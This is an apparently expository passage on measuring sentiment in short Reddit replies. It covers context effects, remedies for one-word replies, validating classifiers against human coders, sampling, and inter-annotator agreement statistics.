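Most Reddit comments are fairly short. *Evidence of Online Performance Deterioration in User Sessions on Reddit* (2016) reports a median length of 86 characters, or roughly 15 words, and a mean of 168 characters, raised by some very long comments. Average length varies by community. In *The incel lexicon* (2021), comments averaged 24 words in incel communities, 54 in feminist communities, and 30 in a random sample. In the five political subreddits that *Promoting Constructive Deliberation* (2024) draws on, comments averaged 36 words and the replies to them 33.

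None of these figures gives the share of comments with only one or two words. The closest is from *TrollSpot* (2018), which reports that roughly 20% of comments on a news-commenting platform had fewer than ten words.

The share on Reddit must also depend on local customs. MakeUseOf, a technology site, advises Reddit users to upvote a comment they agree with instead of replying "this" or "lol". A subreddit whose moderators enforce this advice will have few such replies, while a joke forum may have thousands. Researchers should count them in their own data before averaging sentiment scores, which is easy to do. In the study of American health insurers, casual remarks of this kind accounted for much of the positive total.

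### Are short texts harder to classify?

Some studies find that models judge short texts less accurately than longer ones. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Contextually Aligned Online Reviews to Measure LLMs' Performance Disparities*, asked six language models to guess the 1-to-10 ratings of thousands of Chinese-language hotel reviews. On reviews from Taiwan in their original layout, GPT-4o's mean squared error was 3.56 for texts under 50 characters and 1.85 for longer ones. It guessed the exact rating for 27% of the short reviews and 36% of the long ones.

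The largest Llama 3 model predicted the exact rating about equally often for both review lengths (38% and 37%), but its mean squared error was higher on short reviews (2.78 against 1.91). Its errors on short reviews were therefore larger, which accuracy alone would not show.

Emoji-only posts are also very short inputs. *FinMoji* (2026) trained transformer models, including Twitter-RoBERTa, on financial posts and found that they did worse with emojis alone than with text alone. It suggests that a few emojis are too little input for the attention mechanism. Logistic regression, a simpler model, did not do worse with emojis alone, so the emojis did contain usable information.

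Other studies found short texts easier to classify. *COVID-19 Public Sentiment Insights and Machine Learning for Tweets Classification* (Samuel, Ali and colleagues, 2020) tested two older methods on tweets about the coronavirus. Naive Bayes classified 91% of short tweets correctly but only 57% of longer ones. For logistic regression, the figures were 74% and 52%. Both methods work mainly from individual words, so they have more trouble when a text contains several opinions. A transformer should handle such texts better.

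A single word can also be clear to people. In *Unveiling factors influencing judgment variation in Sentiment Analysis*, Kellert, Gómez-Rodríguez and Zaman (2024) looked at the star ratings that accompanied particular words in the titles of Spanish-language TripAdvisor reviews. Ratings varied least for words that made up the whole title, such as "Excellent!". They varied more for neutral words like "ok", which can mean "nothing special" or "better than I expected".

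Short length is not a problem in itself for transformers either. *Transformers are Short Text Classifiers* (2022) trained several of them on short texts for tasks other than sentiment, and RoBERTa reached 99.8% accuracy on one two-class task. However, a model may be less accurate on texts that differ in length from its training texts. In *Text Length Adaptation in Sentiment Classification* (2019), Amplayo, Lim and Hwang trained BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, on long reviews and tested it on short ones. Its error rate was 3 to 5 points higher than that of a model trained on short reviews. Training on short reviews and testing on long ones raised the error rate by 6 to 10 points. They suggest that a word like "good" expresses stronger approval in a short review than in a long one. Their short English reviews averaged 22 words, about as long as a typical benchmark tweet, so the experiment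 provides little evidence about one-word replies such as "No".

These results are easier to reconcile if the main obstacle is missing information. "Excellent!" above a hotel review is clearly an opinion about the hotel, but the reply "This" expresses no opinion until the reader knows what it refers to.

An experiment in *Emo Pillars* (Shvets, 2025) supports this explanation. Shvets had a language model write statements by characters in stories, then rewrite them so that readers would need to know the situation to recognise the emotion. One statement that began "I'm really scared right now" became "I'm not sure what to do. I need to land this plane." A RoBERTa model that received the statements without the situation had a macro F1 of 0.81 on the originals and 0.65 on the rewritten versions. Training on rewritten statements raised the score on the rewritten versions only to 0.69.

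Many short Reddit comments are like those rewritten statements. Yang and colleagues found the comment "Wow!!!" labeled as excitement and surprise in GoEmotions, and they listed nine other emotions that would also fit, from admiration to anger.

### What changes when people see the parent

Several teams have had people label comments both with and without the parent. Most of them studied hate or toxicity instead of sentiment.

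| Source | Texts | Classes | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit replies | Hate, counter-hate, neutral | 38.3% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 news comments | Toxic, not toxic | 5.3% |
| Experiment described in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* | 250 comments | Toxic, not toxic | 5% |

The largest change is in Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, the only one of the three that used Reddit. One group of crowd workers read the parent comment and then the reply, and another read only the reply. "Found the short guy!" seems neutral on its own, but it becomes an attack when the reader can see that it answers a man of average height who was ranting about seats and other people's height.

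They say in their abstract that judgments changed for most comments, but the figure they report is 38.3%. Of the replies labelled counter-hate with the parent visible, 55.1% had been labelled neutral without it, as had 34.2% of those labelled hate. (Their text describes these changes in the opposite direction, but each row of their table groups replies by the label they received with the parent visible.) Combined with the overall class shares, the table implies that about 63% of replies looked neutral without their parents and 49% with them. Many of the replies labelled neutral without their parents were therefore attacks or objections to attacks.

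*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) found much less change. The share of raters who called a comment toxic differed for 33.9% of comments, but only 5.3% switched between toxic and not toxic. The parent usually made a comment look milder. For example, "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile unless the parent asked for the title of a movie with "hell out" in it.

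Earlier evidence suggests the opposite. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), raters who saw the parent comment and the discussion title called more comments toxic than raters who saw neither. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) likewise describes an experiment in which 5% of labels changed, mostly to toxic.

The difference between 38% and 5% probably comes more from the texts and classes than from Reddit. Yu and colleagues searched for conversations containing hate words, and whether a reply counts as counter-hate depends by definition on what it answers. Xenos and colleagues took a random sample of comments, most of which nobody found toxic. Both teams also compared labels from different raters, so some labels would have changed even if everyone had seen the same text. Neither collection consists mainly of short replies, and the news comments averaged 57 words,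 which is long enough for a writer to make the meaning clear.

Some evidence suggests that short replies are harder to interpret. *Why They Link* (2026) asked crowd workers why people had included links in their tweets. The workers reached no consensus, or found the reason unclear, for 26.9% of all tweets, 41.3% of short tweets, 44.7% of replies and 48.7% of short replies. The same workers agreed more when they saw part of the thread for two such tweets, but two tweets are too few to support a firm conclusion.

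### What changes when a model receives the parent

A model may also do better when it sees the parent comment, but so far the gains are modest. Yu and colleagues trained one RoBERTa classifier on replies alone and another on replies with their parent comments, and average F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.61. They found that in 48% of the errors fixed by adding the parent comment, the reply alone did not contain enough information.

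Xenos and colleagues put the parent in front of each comment and ran both through Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, without retraining it, which is closer to what a researcher with a ready-made classifier would do. This made no visible difference over all comments, but it reduced the error on those that people rated at least 0.2 higher or lower in toxicity when they saw the parent. The benefit may therefore be real for replies like "No" even if it is hard to see in an average over a whole forum.

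The parent comment alone may not give enough context, since "Same" often answers another "Same". *Causal Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2026) varied the number of preceding turns a model received from 0 to 200 and found that about ten turns gave most of the improvement, but it used spoken-style dialogues, where a turn may be only a few words. Yu and colleagues, however, found no benefit from adding the title of the Reddit discussion.

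Modern language models can take a whole thread as input, but they do not necessarily use it as people would. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) tested seven models on news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 too often labelled comments toxic if they contained the word "you", which is more common deep in a thread. Its labels therefore showed toxicity rising with depth, although crowd workers' labels showed a slight fall. Adding the parent comment to the input increased the error in this trend among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level.

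Yue also measured how much more likely a reply was to be rated toxic if its parent was toxic. For human raters, the ratio rose from 2.48 to 3.36 when they could see the parent. For every language model, it fell when the parent was added. A researcher who adds context therefore has to check the new labels too.

### Thirty short replies in an invented thread

Suppose the bus thread has 70 full comments, of which 28 are negative, 28 neutral and 14 positive. Coded as −1, 0 and +1, they average −0.20. The thread then receives 30 short replies. The labels here are also invented.

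| Reply | Number | Model's label | Parent's label | What the writer is doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks" | 8 | Positive | Neutral | Thanking someone for an answer |
| "lol" | 6 | Positive | Negative | Laughing at a sarcastic complaint |
| "This" | 4 | Positive | Negative | Agreeing with a complaint |
| "Same" | 8 | Neutral | Negative | Reporting the same problem |
| "Source?" | 4 | Neutral | Negative | Asking for evidence of a planned cut |

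The model labels 18 of the 30 replies positive (60%) and 12 neutral (40%). The whole thread's average becomes (14 + 18 − 28) ÷ 100, or +0.04, and the negative share falls from 40% to 28%. The thread now appears slightly positive, although 12 of the new replies agree with complaints and none praises the timetable.

If the model had labelled all thirty replies neutral, the average would have been −0.14. This is closer to the original −0.20, but the thread would still look milder only because more people had replied.

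The result depends on the share of short replies, s:

$$\text{mean} = (1-s)(-0.20) + s(0.60)$$

The average is zero when s is 25%. A subreddit with 10% short replies of this kind would score −0.12 and one with 30% would score +0.04, even if the full comments in both had the same mix of labels. A researcher comparing the two might conclude that people in the second subreddit liked the timetable better, when they only posted "Thanks" and "lol" more often.

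### What the remedies measure

Researchers can handle short replies in several ways, but each changes what the average describes.

| Method | Result for the invented thread | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model's labels | +0.04 | All comments, each counted once |
| Drop short replies | −0.20 | Comments of three or more words |
| Report them separately | −0.20 and +0.60 | Full comments and short replies |
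| Weight by length | −0.19 | The average word |
| Add the parent to the input | −0.36 if the parent decides every label | The exchange more than the reply |
| Code what the reply does | −0.20, plus counts of each type | The tone of full comments and the function of short ones |

Dropping short replies is simple and has a technical argument behind it. *How Will Your Tweet Be Received?* (2021), a study on predicting responses to tweets, notes that its sentiment classifier relies on a message having enough words. But dropping short replies excludes anyone who posts nothing longer, including the twelve people who agreed with a complaint. If one community writes shorter comments than another, it loses more of its members' opinions. A length limit would also remove "Terrible", which is clear in reply to "How is the new timetable?"

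A researcher could instead drop only the replies that seem to need their parent. Xenos and colleagues trained a BERT model to predict from a comment alone whether its toxicity score would change in context. Given one comment whose score changed and one whose score did not, the model ranked the first higher about 80% of the time. They suggest that readers can often tell too, since a reply like "NO!!" obviously answers something. Nobody seems to have tested this approach for sentiment.

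Reporting short replies separately keeps all the data and shows readers where the positive average comes from, but it doesn't make the +0.60 any more valid. Because there are so few distinct replies, the researcher can print the most common ones next to their labels so that readers can judge whether the labels are right.

Weighting by length gives a 30-word comment thirty times as much influence as a one-word reply. If every full comment in the invented thread has 30 words and every short reply has one, the average is −0.19, and the short replies barely affect it. The drawback is that one person's 300-word rant counts as much as ten 30-word comments and 300 times as much as "Same", although several people saying "Same" may be better evidence of a widespread problem.

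Adding the parent supplies the missing information, but Twitter-RoBERTa was fine-tuned on single tweets and was not trained to label only one part of a combined input. Shvets warns that a model trained without context may ignore it or pick up emotion from it as well as from the target text. With a 30-word parent and a one-word reply, the model could easily label the parent instead of the reply. If that happened throughout the invented thread, 22 of the thirty replies would become negative and the average would fall to −0.36, because the model would count the complaints again each time somebody answered them. Human coders who saw the parents but labelled only the replies might call the twelve agreements negative, the eight thanks positive and the rest neutral, for an average of −0.18.

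Context can also influence human coders' judgments. In *How Will Your Tweet Be Received?*, annotators judged the overall sentiment of a tweet's replies without seeing the tweet, so that their own reaction to it would not influence them. Yu and colleagues gave annotators only the parent as context, partly because a full conversation can affect annotators' own stance.

The last option is to code short replies as agreement, disagreement, thanks, laughter or a question, and leave them out of the sentiment average. A word list can code many replies such as "Thanks", "lol" and "Source?", but it will miss sarcasm. Coding "No" requires reading the parent message, because "No" can answer a question as well as express disagreement. "This" nearly always means agreement, but only the parent message shows what the writer agrees with.

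Labelled data for agreement already exists. *STEntConv* (2024) uses DEBAGREEMENT, a set of 42,894 comment-reply pairs from five political subreddits, which trained crowd workers labelled as agreement, disagreement or neutral. All three workers chose the same label for only 16,723 pairs (39%), so the task is hard even with the parent visible. Still, when Yu and colleagues trained their model on this data before the hate-speech data, average F1 with the parent included rose from 0.61 to 0.63.

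For the bus thread, this method would give an average of −0.20 for the full comments, and would count twelve agreements with complaints, eight thanks, six laughs and four requests for evidence. The twelve agreements probably undercount the people who shared the complaints, since anyone who followed Reddit etiquette would have upvoted the complaint instead of replying "This".

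## Checking a model against human coders

The only good way to find out how well a classifier works on a subreddit is to have people label some of the subreddit's comments and compare their labels with the model's. In *What's the Tone?*, Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues (2020) tested ready-made sentiment tools on Dutch economic news, which they expected to be fairly easy to classify because nearly everyone agrees that rising unemployment is bad. Most of the tools were still unreliable, and the researchers recommend a check against human coding for every new language, subject and type of text.

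### The concept and the codebook

Coders need to know what they are judging. For the bus thread, a researcher might ask them to judge the tone of a comment's wording as a regular reader of the subreddit would take it. In *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (2026), people labeled 588 newspaper articles under instructions that defined sentiment as the tone and emotional content of the language, not the economic substance. Under that definition, "They've cut the 11 p.m. bus" is neutral, but it would be negative if coders were judging substance, because the cut is bad news.

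A study can define sentiment in a way that suits its purpose but differs from the definition the model learned. In *Analyzing Public Discourse on Urbanism*, coders judged 300 YouTube comments by the opinion they expressed about a city or its transport, so "great video!" counted as neutral. Twitter-RoBERTa learned to classify overall tone and would very likely label that comment positive. It labelled about 30 of the 122 comments that coders judged neutral as positive, and some of those labels may be correct by the standard it was trained on. They are still errors for this study, because its readers want to know what people think of cities.

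The codebook, which contains the coders' written rules, should say what to do with each kind of comment that might end up as neutral. These rules would work for the bus thread:

| Kind of comment | Label |
|---|---|
| Fact or question without evident feeling | Neutral |
| Praise and complaint of about equal weight | Mixed |
| Slight feeling | Positive or negative, however slight |
| Sarcasm | The tone the writer means |
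| Meaning unclear even with the parent comment | Unclear |

The model has no label for mixed or unclear comments, so the researcher has to decide before scoring how to treat them. One option is to calculate the results twice, once counting these comments as neutral and once leaving them out.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) recommends trying the codebook on a small random sample, reviewing the difficult cases, and revising the rules. The final test should exclude the comments in that sample, since the coders have already discussed them. It should also exclude comments that the researcher used to choose a model or a cutoff. A validation checklist published by GESIS, a German social-science institute, calls for a test set of human labels that were not used to build the measure.

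### Drawing the sample

The simplest valid sample is a random draw from all the comments the study will report on. A random draw also makes it easy to calculate each comment's chance of selection, which a researcher needs in order to correct the published totals later using the human labels.

The sample should cover the full period and many threads. Comments in one thread share a subject and often a running joke, so 200 comments from five threads provide less information than 200 comments from 200 threads. The sample should also include short replies. The YouTube team removed comments under 30 characters before drawing its sample, so its results don't apply to comments like "This" or "Thanks".

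The uncertainty from sampling is easy to estimate. If *p* is the share of labels that are right and *n* is the number of comments, an approximate 95% interval is:

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Twitter-RoBERTa was right on 66% of the 200 Reddit posts that Sharma and Sirts checked, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 73%. VADER was right on 69%, with an interval of about 63% to 75%. The intervals overlap too much to show which tool is more accurate. Halving their width would take four times as many posts.

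If both tools label the same posts, McNemar's test allows a sharper comparison than this. It uses only the posts where one tool is right and the other wrong. The two tools differ by six posts. If VADER were right on six posts that Twitter-RoBERTa got wrong, and never the reverse, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If the counts were 26 and 20, it would occur nearly half the time. Each tool's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a paper that compares classifiers should report these counts. In the YouTube study, Twitter-RoBERTa was right on 60% of comments and VADER on 47%, a difference that was very unlikely to be due to chance by McNemar's test.

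Results for a rare class are much less certain. If 20 of 200 comments are negative and the model finds 15 of them, its recall is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 89% by Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small counts. That interval is too wide for the researcher to tell a mediocre model from a very good one.

### Sampling by predicted label

To get more examples of the rare classes, researchers sometimes draw the same number of comments, say 100, from each label the model assigned. This gives a more precise estimate of how often each label is right, but the combined accuracy no longer estimates the model's accuracy on the whole corpus. Suppose a model labels 70% of a corpus neutral, 20% negative and 10% positive, and these labels are right 60%, 90% and 90% of the time. The combined accuracy in an equal sample would be about 80%, while the model's accuracy on the corpus is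 69%.

| Model's label | Right in an equal sample | Right per 1,000 comments in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60 of 100 | 420 of 700 |
| Negative | 90 of 100 | 180 of 200 |
| Positive | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| **All** | **240 of 300 (80%)** | **690 of 1,000 (69%)** |

The model's 80% accuracy on the sample overstates its accuracy on the corpus by 11 points, because the label it classifies least accurately makes up a third of the sample but 70% of the corpus. Weighting each label's accuracy by its share of the corpus corrects this: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.69.

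Recall can be even further off. Suppose that 30 of the 100 sampled comments labeled neutral are really negative, as are 5 of the 100 labeled positive. In the sample, the model has found 90 of 125 negative comments, or 72%. In 1,000 comments from the corpus, it would find 180 negative comments and miss 215 (210 labeled neutral and 5 labeled positive), so its recall is only 46%.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), for example, tested a classifier that labels people's messages to chatbots as collaborative or directive. Three annotators labeled 100 of 3,171 messages, balanced across tasks and the classifier's two labels. The stated reason for balancing is that a dominant label could otherwise inflate agreement. That concern is fair, but without weighting, the results describe the balanced sample and not the full set of messages.

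### What the coders see

Coders who see only the comment have the same information as the model, so their labels show how well the model interprets that text. But researchers usually want to report what a reply means in its thread. The gold label should then come from people who can see at least the parent comment and have clear instructions to label only the reply.

Gandy, Ivanitskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Public Health Discussions on Social Media*, went further with YouTube comments on news reports about the opioid crisis. Their coder read the comments in order, in the context of the wider discussion, and also used the video transcripts. A second coder labelled a subset, and the two agreed well (kappa 0.73), though the interval was wide (0.57 to 0.89).

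Researchers can separate a model's misreadings from errors caused by missing context by having coders label each comment twice, first alone and then after seeing the parent comment. If the model matches 150 of 200 labels from the first round and 130 from the second, it is 75% accurate on isolated comments but only 65% accurate on what they mean in the thread. The ten-point difference is mostly due to the missing parent comment.

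Coders should also work separately and without seeing the model's labels, because people tend to accept a label they are shown. *NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026) gave each of its two annotators a personal login to an application that showed only that person's labels.

*Beyond the Keyword* (2026) had two people independently label 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety, and their kappa was only 0.38. Reviewers who could see those labels then settled on a reference label for each post. Another annotator, who saw neither the earlier labels nor any model's predictions, labelled a random 200 of the posts and matched the reference on 60.5%, with an interval of 54.0% to 67.5%. A classifier with 60% accuracy on these reference labels would therefore do about as well as a new human coder with the same guidelines.

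### Measuring agreement

Before scoring the model, the researcher should find out how well the coders agree with each other. Cohen's kappa can measure this too, with *p*ₒ as the observed agreement and *p*ₑ as the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here are invented labels from two coders for 200 comments in the bus thread:

| Coder A | Coder B: negative | Coder B: neutral | Coder B: positive | Total |
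|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 30 | 18 | 2 | 50 |
| Neutral | 8 | 92 | 10 | 110 |
| Positive | 2 | 10 | 28 | 40 |
| **Total** | 40 | 120 | 40 | 200 |

The coders agree on 30 + 92 + 28 = 150 comments, so *p*ₒ is 0.75. Coder A labels 25% of the comments negative and coder B 20%. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would choose "negative" for 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of comments. The same calculation gives 0.55 × 0.60 = 33% for neutral and 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% for positive. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.42, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.42) ÷ (1 − 0.42) = 0.57.

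Raw agreement can't replace this calculation. In *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026), two annotators checked social-media posts for several forms of hostility, 100 posts for each. Their raw agreement was 93% for both "negative evaluation" and "action orientation", but kappa was 0.73 for one and 0.50 for the other.

Those values imply chance agreement of about 74% and 86%. Two people would agree 86% of the time by chance if each applied the label to only seven or eight posts in 100. If they disagreed on seven posts, they would both have applied the label to only about four. The rest of their 93% agreement would come from posts that clearly did not fit the label.

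Fleiss' kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, allows more than two coders. One form of alpha also treats the labels as ordered, so confusing negative with positive counts as a larger disagreement than confusing either with neutral. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) prefer this form because their coders' disagreements suggested that people see the three labels as a scale. They suggest a minimum alpha of 0.4 between coders and 0.6 between a coder's first and second labels for the same text. These limits are lenient compared with the 0.667 that Baral and colleagues cite as the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions, though their own three-class labels reached only 0.455.

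### Why accuracy can hide a useless negative class

Now suppose that a model labels 200 comments from a technical subreddit where most people ask and answer questions. The counts are invented.

| Gold label | Model: negative | Model: neutral | Model: positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 2 | 17 | 1 | 20 |
| Neutral | 2 | 156 | 2 | 160 |
| Positive | 0 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Total** | 4 | 181 | 15 | 200 |

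The model labels 170 of the 200 comments correctly, an accuracy of 85%, but labelling every comment neutral would give 80%. It finds only 2 of the 20 negative comments, and half of its negative labels are wrong. A study that used it to look for complaints would report that 2% of comments were negative when the true share is 10%.

Mozetič and colleagues found something similar when they applied two classifiers to tweets about environmental issues. A general English model trained on about 90,000 tweets had an accuracy of 60.4%, while a specialised one trained on about 20,000 environmental tweets had 55.6%. But the specialised model's alpha was much higher, at 0.40 against 0.24. This is partly because 60.2% of the tweets were neutral, so always choosing neutral would have given almost the same accuracy as the general model.

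The dominant class can also be negative. In Gandy and colleagues' test data, 88% of comments were negative, so a tool that labelled everything negative would have been 88% accurate. ChatGPT 4.0 labelled 98% of the comments negative, and its kappa against the human codes was poor.

Results for each class also help explain a published total. In the YouTube study, Twitter-RoBERTa found 79.6% of the negative comments but only 45.9% of the neutral ones, and labelled 29.5% of the neutral ones negative. In the validation sample, 34.3% of comments were negative, compared with 44.8% in the whole corpus. The study attributes this difference to the sample's equal numbers of short, medium and long comments.

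However, people labelled the validation comments, while the model labelled the corpus. The reported error rates imply that the model also labelled about 42% of the validation comments negative. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the model overusing the negative label, and the corpus may be considerably less negative than the published 44.8%.

Researchers should report scores for short and long comments separately for the same reason. If a model is right on 80% of long comments and 40% of short ones, its accuracy is 72% in a subreddit where 20% of comments are short and 60% in one where half are. The separate scores might help someone who wanted to use the model on a third subreddit, but neither overall figure would. The YouTube team sampled by length but did not publish separate scores for the three length groups. Ideally, researchers would publish the full confusion matrix, with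 counts, for each group, so that readers can calculate any score they need and spot errors like the apparent mix-up in Sharma and Sirts's table.

### How far people agree

Researchers use human labels as the standard because people have usually been better at the task. Van Atteveldt and colleagues' *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (2021) compared trained coders, crowd workers, dictionaries and machine-learning models on a validation set of Dutch economic headlines. People performed best. Deep learning did much better than the dictionaries, none of which came close to acceptable validity, but it still fell short of people. (Language models have improved a great deal since then.)

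Human coders can outperform a dictionary without agreeing with each other very often. Baral and colleagues' annotators labelled sentences from tweets by Nepali politicians and journalists. In *Mawqif-XT* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026), three people labelled Arabic tweets about women driving, electric cars and a change to the school year. WS-DL's *A Battle of Opinions* (2025), a post on a research group's blog, compares six people's labels for tweets about a South African township. The table gives Cohen's kappa for two coders and Fleiss' kappa for more than two, all on three sentiment labels.

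| Source | Texts | Coders | All coders agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Analyzing Public Discourse on Urbanism* | 300 YouTube comments | 2 | 69.7% | 0.53 |
| Albalawi and colleagues | 996 tweets | 3 | 54.2% | 0.49 |
| Baral and colleagues | 4,943 sentences | 2 | 65.5% | 0.47 |
| WS-DL | 100 tweets | 6 | Not reported | 0.39 |

Most of the disagreement is about whether a sentence is neutral. Baral and colleagues' two annotators gave opposite labels, one positive and one negative, to 2.4% of sentences, or about 7% of their disagreements. The first annotator saw sentiment more readily, labelling 29.5% of sentences neutral compared with the second's 45.0%. The second annotator labelled 47% of the first one's positive sentences neutral.

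*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports how annotators disagreed when labeling a set of tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The most common disagreement was between negative and neutral, with 1,448 pairs of labels, followed by positive and neutral, with 420.

Opposite labels are sometimes more common. In *Mawqif-XT*, 32% of sentiment disagreements did not involve the neutral label. Of the 75 YouTube comments that the first coder called positive, the second called 22 neutral and 12 negative. That team found that people often use words like "nice" sarcastically under videos of bad driving, so some of the opposite labels may come from sarcasm that only one coder recognised. Researchers should therefore report disagreements about neutral separately from those between positive and negative. If coders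 differ mostly about neutral, the balance between positive and negative comments is fairly reliable even if the size of the neutral class is not.

Some teams report very high agreement. *NepEMO* reports that the three annotators of its Nepali Reddit posts reached "almost perfect" agreement on the usual scale for Fleiss' kappa. Its rule that sarcastic posts be labeled neutral may have raised agreement by sparing annotators a difficult judgment.

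### Can a model beat its coders?

Mozetič and colleagues propose that agreement between people sets an approximate upper limit on a classifier's performance. In their collection of 1.6 million labelled tweets in 13 languages, annotators of the English tweets agreed with an alpha of 0.61, and the classifier reached 0.52. For Polish, the classifier stopped improving at 0.54, just below the annotators' 0.57, even as the team added more labelled tweets.

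WS-DL's results seem to contradict this. The first version of Twitter-RoBERTa had a kappa of 0.73 against the majority label of the six raters, while kappas between pairs of raters were only 0.20 to 0.58. These figures don't show that the model is more reliable than people, because it was compared with the majority label rather than with individual raters.

But a majority is easier to match than an individual, because some individual errors cancel out. Suppose that a comment has two possible labels and that each coder, like the model, independently picks the right one 80% of the time. Two coders then agree 68% of the time. A majority of three is right 90% of the time, so the model agrees with it 74% of the time and appears more accurate than the coders, although it is only as accurate as each of them. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark for image generators with three human labels per image,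 warns against this mistake. A fair comparison scores each coder against the majority of the others, and the model against those same majorities.

This may not explain all of WS-DL's result, since the model also had a kappa of 0.72 with one individual rater. But with 100 tweets, a single pair can agree unusually well by chance.

### What happens to disputed comments

Coders will label some comments differently. Researchers can take a majority vote, ask the coders to discuss the comment, or bring in another person, as Albalawi and colleagues did. They can also discard the comment, which makes the dataset cleaner and the model look better.

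Baral and colleagues removed 1,704 sentences on which their annotators chose different classes, about a third of those that both could label. Their best fine-tuned model was 89% accurate on test sentences from the remainder. If that model matched the first annotator on half of the disputed sentences, its accuracy on the full collection would be about 76%. Baral and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are higher than they would be on all sentences, and that the benchmark is a poor test of the boundary between neutral and positive.

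The same filter would also raise a human coder's score. The new annotator in *Beyond the Keyword* matched the reference on 75.5% of posts whose labels the reviewers had recorded as a consensus, but on only 43.6% of those that had needed a decision. Dropping the second group would have raised the annotator's score by 15 points. The low agreement on that group also shows that settling a dispute doesn't necessarily produce a label the next reader would accept.

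Gandy and colleagues removed a broader group, all comments that their coder found neutral or unclear, more than a third of the total. Their test can measure how well a tool separates negative from positive comments, but not how often it would label a neutral comment negative, and real threads contain plenty of neutral comments.

A researcher can avoid most of this by keeping every comment in the test and reporting accuracy separately for unanimous and disputed comments. The published data should also include each coder's original label, so that readers can see where coders disagreed, as in "negative, negative, neutral".

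### Coding error and real ambiguity

Disagreement between coders may be error, which the researcher should reduce with better rules, training and supervision. But if the text supports more than one reading, forcing the coders to agree removes information about how people understand it.

Some disagreement is clearly error. One annotator labelled more than 95% of the roughly 275,000 Spanish tweets in Mozetič and colleagues' collection. This person labelled 40,116 tweets twice, and the alpha between the two rounds was only 0.24. Models got worse as the team trained them on more of these labels. Having each coder label some comments twice is an easy way to detect this kind of inconsistency.

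Coders also disagree because they apply different standards. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) reports that two trained raters agreed on 89.6% of texts when judging whether they were about body weight, but kappa was only 0.69. It attributes the low kappa to one rater applying the label more often than the other, with little disagreement on clear cases. Baral and colleagues' annotators differed in the same way over the neutral label. A rule with a few borderline examples might well reduce this kind of disagreement.

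The Setswana data probably contain both error and ambiguity. Abdulmumin and colleagues argue that political comments in Setswana are often indirect or ironic, so that a reader may reasonably see either a fact or a criticism. But agreement also fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last, and two annotators increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests fatigue. (These values are on Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance agreement is the same for every dataset, so they aren't comparable with the others here.)

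They also found that agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three annotators labelled within the same minute, and 0.65 on those labelled more than a day apart. They take this as a reason to have annotators work at the same time. But near-perfect agreement on such a subjective task could also mean that the annotators sat together and discussed the tweets, which was possible even though the annotation tool hid their labels from one another.

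The best recent evidence for ambiguity comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who replicated text-coding tasks from 14 published political science studies. They drew 100 random texts from each study and wrote a codebook for one yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is negative campaigning. The three authors, all PhD students, coded the texts without discussing them, and 13 language models coded them using the same codebooks. Another 165 people recruited online each coded 20 texts from one study.

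Agreement among the three authors varied widely. Their alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric, the task closest to sentiment. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the average agreement among people was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an average agreement with people between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the human average was 0.28, and the averages for those models were between 0.29 and 0.44.

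People and models also had trouble with the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues set one coder's labels aside and checked whether the other two coders agreed. In the studies with higher agreement, the models matched the set-aside labels on about 89% of texts where the other two agreed and 66% where they differed. The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided people. Online workers showed the same pattern, although their labels matched the authors' labels less well than the models' labels did.

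Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from unclear texts or rules, and that researchers shouldn't automatically count a model as wrong when it differs from a human label. To test the effect of the rules, they rewrote one study's codebook with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Alpha among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed better with people, but two small ones did worse, perhaps because they had trouble following the longer instructions.

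The size of the human improvement is uncertain because the same three people had already coded the same texts and helped revise the rules. The low starting point is partly due to the design, since the coders had no training and the team wrote the original codebooks from short descriptions in the articles, with help from GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models. The experiment is still good evidence that vague instructions cause disagreement, because most of the better models improved too.

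It is weaker evidence that the remaining disputed texts have no right answer, because people and models may find a text hard for the same reason and both get it wrong. Agreement can be misleading too, since three outsiders and 13 models might all mistake the in-joke "Blessed by the 14 again" for praise. A researcher could distinguish ambiguity from ignorance by showing the disputed comments to members of the subreddit, or by giving coders more of the thread. If these readers agree, the earlier coders lacked information.

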